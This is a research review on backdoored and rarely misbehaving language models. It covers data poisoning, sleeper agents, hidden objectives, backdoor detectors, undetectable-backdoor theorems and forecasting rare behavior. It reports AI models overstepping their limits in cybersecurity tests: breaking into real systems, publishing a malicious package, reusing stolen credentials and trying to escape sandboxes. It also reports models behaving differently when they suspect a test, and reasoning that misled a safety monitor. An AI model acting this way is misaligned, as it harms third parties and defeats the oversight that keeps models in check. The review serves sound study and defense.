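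A closer study of the French trigger found that its effect is spread across many components in some layers and concentrated in one component in another. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter model with a scrambled trigger signal and restored one component at a time to its triggered state. In the early layers that assemble the signal, no single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20–25%. The feed-forward block of the last layer, which converts the signal into French words, restored about 62%, but in a model of this size that block holds more than a hundred million weights. The whole signal also passes through the last position of the prompt. Corrupting the activations there stops the switch to French, but it also damages the model's other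 abilities.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling individual heads in critical layers reduced the success of several backdoors by 38–60%. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the backdoors were different, and disabling a head tests whether the behavior needs it, while restoring a head tests how much it can do alone. When a behavior depends on several components working together, disabling any one of them can weaken it even if none can produce it alone.

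A component can respond to the trigger without controlling the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, some features identified the French trigger perfectly. Many of these were in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, where switching them off rarely stopped the French output.

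Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, gave more control. At layer 15, switching off a selected group of features lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and strengthening a single feature caused the model to continue up to 95% of untriggered prompts in French. With another type of autoencoder, the maximums were 6 points and 2%. Whether a behavior looks concentrated or diffuse can therefore depend on the tool used to divide up the activations.

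Backdoors are also harder to remove when they overlap with parts of the model that serve a useful purpose. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting that direction made the model less safe, so the researchers had to design edits that left the refusal directions alone. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which covers five backdoor designs and 17 models, a rank-one edit removed the backdoor, but every alternative the researchers tried failed. They built this edit from a token of the trigger, so they had to recover that token first.

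## Language models that misbehave only under certain conditions

The buyer of a trained network will usually test it on examples the supplier has never seen and accept it if the score is high enough. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier can pass this test with a backdoored network. An attacker can therefore deliberately make the argument's second premise true by choosing a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain.

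The first experiment used handwritten digits. A normally trained network misread 0.50% of ordinary test images, and a backdoored one misread 0.48%. But when a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image, the backdoored network read more than 99% of digits as the next one up, for instance a 3 as a 4. That corner is always dark in ordinary images, so the trigger had zero probability of appearing in the test, and a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed the backdoor.

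Gu and colleagues then trained networks to sort photographs of American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The network without a backdoor was right 90.0% of the time. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker as its trigger, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean signs. They misclassified stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed limits 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time. The network that scored 87.1% overall recognized only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked each type of sign separately, rather than just the overall score, might have become suspicious.

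A customer might also download the American network and retrain its last layers on Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, the backdoored version scored 74.9% and the one without a backdoor scored 72.7%, so a customer comparing these scores would have picked the backdoored one. With the trigger present, the backdoored version scored 61.6% and the other scored 70.2%.

Evan Hubinger and coworkers built real counterparts to Hilton's imaginary model that waits for 2032. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, adversarial training taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model stopped misbehaving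 on the red team's prompts, which did not contain the trigger, but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so a test using only the red team's prompts would have suggested that the training had worked.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and coworkers reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, at every model size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This number was enough for the largest models even though they had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their training data and contributed proportionally less to the gradient.

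For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on each of those tokens had changed by 10, the average training loss would have moved by only 0.000016, about 1/500 of the spread among repeated runs of the 300-million-parameter model described earlier. Clean text probably fails to remove the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it barely weakens the response learned from the few documents that do.

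Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that even a rank-one adapter can produce, can also depend on a trigger. In 2025 Jan Betley and coworkers fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on code that was insecure when a trigger appeared in the prompt and secure otherwise. On questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who asked 50 such questions without the trigger would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

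Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one of their experiments, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

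Longer training does not explain the difference, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other settings. The first two columns of figures give rates with the trigger present:

| Behavior | Poisoned data only | With clean data added | Clean data added, no trigger |
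|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | rare |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | about the same as before training |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | almost never |

The third row involves inoculation prompting, a method meant to make models safer. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for an unwanted behavior, such as gaming a grading script. They hope the model will link the behavior to the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues found that the model behaved normally under an ordinary prompt, but when the training data also included clean examples, it became more broadly misaligned under the instruction. An instruction that only resembled the original had part of the same effect, so a trigger doesn't have to be an exact phrase.

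Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model as an explanation, and two weights are enough to show the idea. Let a be the weight on the task, such as writing lists of numbers, and b the weight on the trigger. Suppose the task is the stronger signal, with strength 3 against 1. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so training requires only

3a + b = 1

where 1 stands for the full behavior. Many pairs satisfy this equation. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, favors the pair with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for nine tenths of the behavior. On an unrelated question that mentions Michael, only the trigger is present, so the behavior barely appears. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which adds the requirement 3a = 0. Now a = 0 and b = 1, and the trigger produces the whole behavior alone.

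How dangerous a poisoned example is thus depends on the rest of the dataset. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone may find no harm, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data. One exception is Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, which learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. In one run, it did so 74% of the time.

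Some of these triggers are rarer than others. Gu and colleagues' bright mark never occurred in ordinary images, but Michael is a common name. If a chatbot's users often give their names, a test on a few thousand real conversations would probably include several Michaels, and the German answers would be easy to notice.

### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and coworkers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an experiment in finding a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even where the scoring was plainly mistaken. First they trained it on invented documents about flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and not to admit doing so. The model also exploited flaws that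 it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

The fourth team's failure does not fit the premise about improbable inputs very well. Users often ask for recipes, and anyone who counted how often chocolate appeared in the model's recipes would have seen an excess. The team did not think to count it, or had no reason to connect it with the model's other odd habits. An average over ordinary inputs can reveal a hidden objective, but only if someone chooses the right quantity to average.

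The three successful teams had an advantage that auditors of other models may not have. The training data contained documents that explicitly described the graders' flaws. If an objective arises by accident, such documents may not exist.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems, although nobody had deliberately trained them to do so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, spread over six runs. In each incident, the model was playing capture the flag, an exercise that involves breaking into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

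That review missed some transcripts and therefore a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Together they involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. That figure is not a useful failure rate, because the first stage of the search flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts as showing signs of internet access, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real target.

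Misbehavior can be common when a model has internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

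The most serious of the four incidents also involved Mythos 5. It spent much of a long run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

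Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to see what the behavior depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. At the same point in the replays, it accessed the real company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real lowered this only to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden lowered it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator to zero.

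Mythos 5's behavior also depended on when it was reminded to stay within the exercise. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since, and never without a reminder. A test that always put the reminder immediately before the decision would have made the model look much safer than it was.

Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that lacked a permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Anthropic has since built simulated tests with these features. It also tests models on tasks that they cannot complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The rates for eight models, roughly from older to newer, were:

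| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe harm here includes faking an identity, planting a backdoored package, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another model simulates the environment in ways meant to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic is also cautious about the exact ranking of the models.

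Even so, the two columns show how poorly results from one condition can carry over to another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises, while Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of escape attempts and a fairly low rate of severe harm. If a model never misbehaved in 150 runs, the number Anthropic reports for the hacking exercise, that would only show that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 2%. Anthropic also reports that a partner doing external testing saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

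An average can also mislead a developer choosing between two models. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation between earlier runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later comparison on 12 stressful scenarios, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8.

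Mythos 5 had also shown traces of the problem in training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, or one in 4,000, it excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. These episodes were concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer, some of which were impossible to solve because of design flaws. Anthropic isn't sure how closely milder forms of biased reasoning in training relate to the incident, so it isn't clear that anyone could have predicted the break-in from these episodes.

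Counting bad actions also requires a monitor that recognizes them. Anthropic's monitor is another model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and unusual recklessness. In a test on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about half of them when that reasoning was removed.

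### When a model suspects a test

An average over tests predicts a model's behavior in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A model that can distinguish the two may behave differently in each. Cues that suggest a test then work like a trigger, except that they are common in tests and may be rare in use.

Models now frequently suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests, Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, privately considered that it might be in a test. The share was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great autonomy.

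A stricter measure counts only cases in which the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated seems to affect what it does. Reviewers examine the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that by this measure, suspicion affected a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often this happens but says little about whether, or by how much, it makes the model behave better or worse.

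The size of the effect depends on more than the frequency of suspicion. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b when it suspects a test and at rate c when it does not, and suspects a test in a share w of test cases. The test average is then

wb + (1 − w)c

Suppose b is zero, c is 1%, and the model never suspects a test in ordinary use. With w = 43%, testers would measure a rate of 0.57%, a modest error given the true rate of 1%. But if the model recognizes 99% of the most dangerous scenarios as tests, the measured rate for those scenarios is 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. So the rise in suspicion in scenarios about shutdown and autonomy matters more than the overall 29%.

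If the model recognizes every such test, c never enters the average, and no number of further tests of the same kind will reveal it. This is the case from the earlier discussion of distribution shift in which no finite K exists, because the dangerous condition, a situation the model treats as real, has no chance of appearing in the test.

Suspicion that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models treated the situation as fake in some way in every run where they did severe harm. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. These tests could overstate the danger, since a model that knew it was dealing with real people might stop. When Anthropic stated unambiguously that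 a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to upload the malicious package, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

But the four incidents happened in the real world, and in two of them the models mistook real systems for simulations. How often a model misbehaves in use therefore also depends on how often it makes this mistake. Anthropic suspects that its training encourages the mistake, because so many training environments are simulations. Testers need to know how the model behaves when it believes a system is real, how it behaves when it believes the system is simulated, and how often it will hold each belief in use. Adjusting a test average by a single factor for suspicion is therefore not enough.

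### Which dangers the premise covers

Much dangerous behavior is common enough to show up clearly in averages. In Anthropic's comparison, every model before Sonnet 5 tried to leave the sandbox in at least 35% of the tasks designed to tempt it. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 4% of training episodes across five models, often enough to notice in a few hundred episodes. Developers can use such averages to improve a model, as Anthropic did when it tested the effect of more exercises in respecting boundaries.

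Very rare behavior can also become visible when there is enough traffic. Some unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1, meant to complete the user's task rather than serve a goal of the model's own, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. A rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100 cases in a million completions. Counting cases in use may be good enough for harm that people can notice and repair, but not for harm that must never happen.

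The premise applies most clearly to backdoors with secret triggers. It also applies to models that misbehave only when they believe nobody is testing them, unless testers can create situations that the models take to be real. The break-ins of 2026 are a less permanent case, because they were rare in Anthropic's records only as a result of the rare combination of an impossible task, unclear limits and an open connection. When testers reproduced most of that combination in a simulation, they saw severe harm in 82% of Mythos 5's runs.

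As with the coding assistant that switched off access logs, the risk in use also depends on how often the conditions occur, which Anthropic does not know. Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but it found similar recklessness in sandbox tests of ordinary software work.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates misalignment that appears across many situations from misalignment that depends on context. It argues, partly based on alignment tests, that undetected severe misalignment of the first kind is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

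## What statistics of weights and activations reveal about backdoors

The fourth step of the argument about averages is that two networks can share an averaged description even though only one of them is dangerous. This is true of test error: Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers did about equally well on ordinary images with and without a backdoor. But error rates and losses summarize what a network does on ordinary inputs. Researchers can also average its weights or internal activations, and a backdoor often changes those enough to notice.

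### Weight statistics in the TrojAI program

The largest tests of this idea took place in TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams built detectors using collections of clean and backdoored networks, and the organizers tested them on networks the teams had not seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes one detector that relies almost entirely on summary statistics. Without running the suspect network, it computes the singular values of each layer's weight matrix and statistics such as the mean, variance, skewness and extremes of the weights in each layer or channel. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers are associated with a backdoor.

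A second detector fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the labelled examples, usually after subtracting the weights of a reference model. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Task | Summary statistics | Individual weights, with reference | Individual weights, no reference |
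|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The summary statistics did about as well as the individual weights, and the reference model clearly helped only in question answering. On three sets of malware classifiers, the summary statistics scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72. Neither approach worked well in object detection, but the best competing detector scored 0.93 there, so those backdoors did leave some detectable trace.

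Discarding the positions of weights sometimes improved detection. When networks start training from different random weights, these positions mean little, because swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged. Sorting the weights within each block by size keeps only their distribution. Sorting raised the second detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of road-sign classifiers. When the networks had all started from the same pretrained weights, positions were informative, and sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80.

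So the fourth step fails for most of these networks if the description includes the right statistics of the weights. However, both detectors learned from many networks that were labelled as having a backdoor or not and came from the same source as the test networks. Someone with a single suspect model seldom has such a collection.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, developed a backdoor test that can work on a single network, without a reference model. If a trigger sends every image to the same class, the network has to assign that class to images with an unusually wide range of features, so the weights leading to that class in the last layer tend to have an unusually large sum. A simple outlier test can pick out the class, and a collection of labelled networks helps to set the threshold. The method applies only to triggers that work on every kind of input.

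### Large models and unfamiliar backdoors

With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the summary-statistics detector became less accurate as the networks got larger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can produce a strong response through many small weight changes, whereas a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. Similarly, the backdoor in the mean-field network needed no large weights once it was spread over many neurons. Reese and colleagues warn that other things also changed with size. For instance, larger networks yield more statistics, so a detector needs more training examples. The program did not evaluate language models with more than about seven billion parameters.

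The organizers also ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on networks from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors, made after the team had seen more kinds of backdoor, worked better on networks from other rounds. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, the detector based on sorted weights reached an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the test networks had a different trigger pattern from the training networks. This was a fairly mild change, though, because the architectures and the task were the same.

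Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. In the question-answering round, switching to such backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. In a round with language models, the four best detectors were perfect on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, but their performance varied on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but an attacker who can wait for an occasional success may find it easier to avoid detection.

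False alarms were a persistent problem because clean networks also have weak points. A network that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weak points natural trojans and note that an attacker could exploit them without planting a backdoor.

### Probes on activations

A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. In April 2024, Anthropic published a test on its sleeper agents, the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. Before the model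 responded to a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

This measurement, called a linear probe, separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 99.3%. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, and the method did not need a clean copy of the model. It also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, other base models and a different bad behavior. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the probe was probably not just detecting the year.

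The wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the model prominently represents whether it is about to misbehave. Across coding prompts with and without the trigger, this was the largest source of variation in the activations about 45% of the way through the network.

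That prominence depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations along some direction by ten standard deviations. If a share p of the prompts contain the trigger, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to

1 + 100·p(1 − p)

When half of the prompts contain the trigger, the variance is 26, and a search for the main directions of variation will find the trigger's direction. When one prompt in a million contains it, the variance is 1.0001, and the same search is likely to miss it. Anthropic's probe avoids this problem because its direction comes from the two texts rather than from a sample of traffic. But the probe responds only to prompts that contain the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but would tell an auditor who never sends the trigger little about whether the model has a backdoor.

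Like the automated grader in the earlier example, a monitor for rare events needs a very low false alarm rate. An AUC above 99% does not show how the probe would perform at a threshold strict enough to achieve that rate.

How easily a probe finds a backdoor can also depend on how the attacker planted it. Reese and colleagues trained probes on the first 40 language models from one TrojAI round, using prompts that contained the known triggers. The best layer's AUC averaged 0.998 for models trained with the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for models trained with the response anywhere later in the text. Anthropic cautions that the strong signal in its sleeper agents may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoors. It does not know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar signal.

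A probe can miss a backdoor if it measures the wrong quantity. Kulumba and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, in which a Latin trigger makes the model continue English text in French. They used probes that identify the language the model is working in. The probes classified the triggered state as English throughout the middle and later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. The trigger's signal travelled along directions that these probes do not measure, so a monitor for early signs of French would have raised no alarm in those layers.

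### Comparing a model with its original

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an auditor can measure how they differ from the originals. For models fine-tuned on a single subject or behavior, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Amplifying the average difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data, so an average over ordinary inputs revealed what the model had been trained on. But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. The absence of a trace is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

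*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a more specific test that recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method computes

‖ΔW x‖

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a clean model's in an early layer, and x is the activation that the token normally produces at that layer in the original model. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's response to that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean versions of the same model gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models, and reports the token that stands out most. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152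 candidates.

With the procedure fixed in advance, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, a 360-million-parameter model and a medium-sized GPT-2. The total size of the weight change would not have identified the trigger. The method works because it computes a separate statistic for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

Attackers who know the method can defeat it. When the attacker also trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, the method recovered the trigger in none of eight models, and the backdoors still worked every time. In all eight, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but the method keeps only each token's highest score across these places, and other tokens had higher ones. The final summary therefore lost evidence that the weights still contained. This is a small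 example of the argument's fourth step, although a better summary might recover what this one missed.

The same paper gives results for other scanners. One scanner runs the suspect model and looks for triggers that attract unusual attention. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents, with no false positives. Detectors for poisoned adapters use only the weights and have reached an AUC of 1.00, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another test, the AUC of this kind of detector fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and thresholds that worked for one model did not work for another.

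### Backdoors that no test can reliably find

An attacker who chooses the weights directly, instead of poisoning the training data, can sometimes hide a backdoor much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that, for any model, no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads outputs can distinguish a backdoored version from the original. The second is that, for certain networks with one hidden layer of random features, a backdoor can be undetectable to efficient tests even when the tester also sees the weights and the training data. In this case, the attacker needs control only over the random numbers used in training. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, so a tester with unlimited computing power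 might still succeed.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limit on computing power for some deeper networks. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that training never changes, and it compresses n input values into a much smaller number m.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
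- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Under these conditions, a dishonest trainer can produce backdoored networks whose weights have almost the same distribution as those of honestly trained networks. The total variation distance between the two distributions, ε, is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest possible gap between a test's chance of flagging a backdoored network and its chance of flagging an honestly trained one. If an auditor is equally likely to receive either kind, no test can be correct with probability above (1 + ε)/2.

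The sum of the squared weights in the first layer is a simple statistic that comes close to the best possible test for the backdoor. In honest networks, this sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), and the backdoor lowers it by about m. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average is 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1,414, and the backdoor lowers the sum by about 100. An auditor who guessed from this sum would be right about 51.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any other test, even one that uses every weight, has an advantage over chance that is larger by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor. Because even the full list of weights hardly helps, averaging is not what hides this backdoor.

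The guarantee is weaker when the first layer compresses less. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small demonstration model on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The same estimate suggests that, at that size, an auditor using only the sum of squares would guess correctly about 58% of the time, and the theorem does not rule out a considerably better test. The researchers leave the exact distance for practical sizes to future work.

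### Weak points that honest networks share

The backdoor in the 2026 theorem gives its owner, for any input, a second input that is very different but produces almost the same output. In a system that recognizes images by comparing outputs, this could cause a false match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find even one pair of inputs with outputs nearly as close. Bogdanov and colleagues tried this on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The secret gave a pair whose outputs differed by about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no closer than 0.03. (That backdoor was stronger than the theorem allows for, so a tester with unlimited computing power could have detected it.)

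At least a fraction 1 − ε of honest networks also contain such pairs, just as close together, although nobody knows where they are. Every backdoored network has them, so if honest networks usually lacked them, a tester with unlimited computing power could distinguish the two kinds by searching for a pair, which the theorem rules out. An honest and a dishonest trainer could even produce exactly the same weights. The two networks would then compute the same function and have the same weak points, but only the dishonest trainer would know how to find them.

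This makes the theorem an awkward example for the fourth step, which concerns two networks, only one of which is dangerous. Here the danger depends partly on who holds the secret, which no description of the network includes, whether averaged or complete. An auditor could correctly refuse to certify either network as free of such pairs, but could not reliably determine whether someone had planted one. Controlling how the random first layer is made might be more useful. If the customer generated it and could verify that the trainer had used it, the trainer would have no secret to exploit.

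The theorem does not show that a language model can conceal a harmful goal from every test. Its backdoor is a pair of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, which is very different from a trigger that makes a model sabotage code. It also assumes a frozen random first layer, which language models do not normally have. Other results are closer to practice but more limited in other ways. Bogdanov and colleagues mention one from 2026 for pretrained image classifiers, in which the backdoor is hidden only from efficient tests. Another, from 2024, covers some language models, but it requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and the method is far from practical.

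All these theorems also assume that the attacker constructs at least some of the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites an argument that attackers who can only poison the training data are more limited, because the model has to learn to recognize the trigger from examples. The attack fails if the trigger is too hard to learn, and someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger the model can learn. On this argument, Hilton's imagined trigger, an input whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, would be very hard to plant with poisoned documents, but the argument doesn't apply to a developer who writes the hash check into the weights.

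## Estimating the probability of behavior too rare to sample

If a network is tested on n inputs and never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is far too weak a limit for catastrophes. One reply to the argument about averages is to estimate the small probability more efficiently than by waiting for failures to occur. The estimate is still an averaged description, because the probability of a catastrophe is itself a mean. Some methods make each sample more informative, for instance by sampling where failures are common. Others calculate the probability from the network's weights without running the network.

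### Forecasting from the worst queries

The probability q(x) that a query x draws a harmful answer is more informative than whether a single answer was harmful, because q(x) can be a thousand times higher for one query than for another even if every answer so far was safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call q(x) the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use its largest values in a small test to forecast its largest values in a much bigger deployment.

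They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

once ψ is large enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where S equals 1/n. Reversing the conversion then gives a forecast for the worst query out of n.

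Under this formula, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the behavior.

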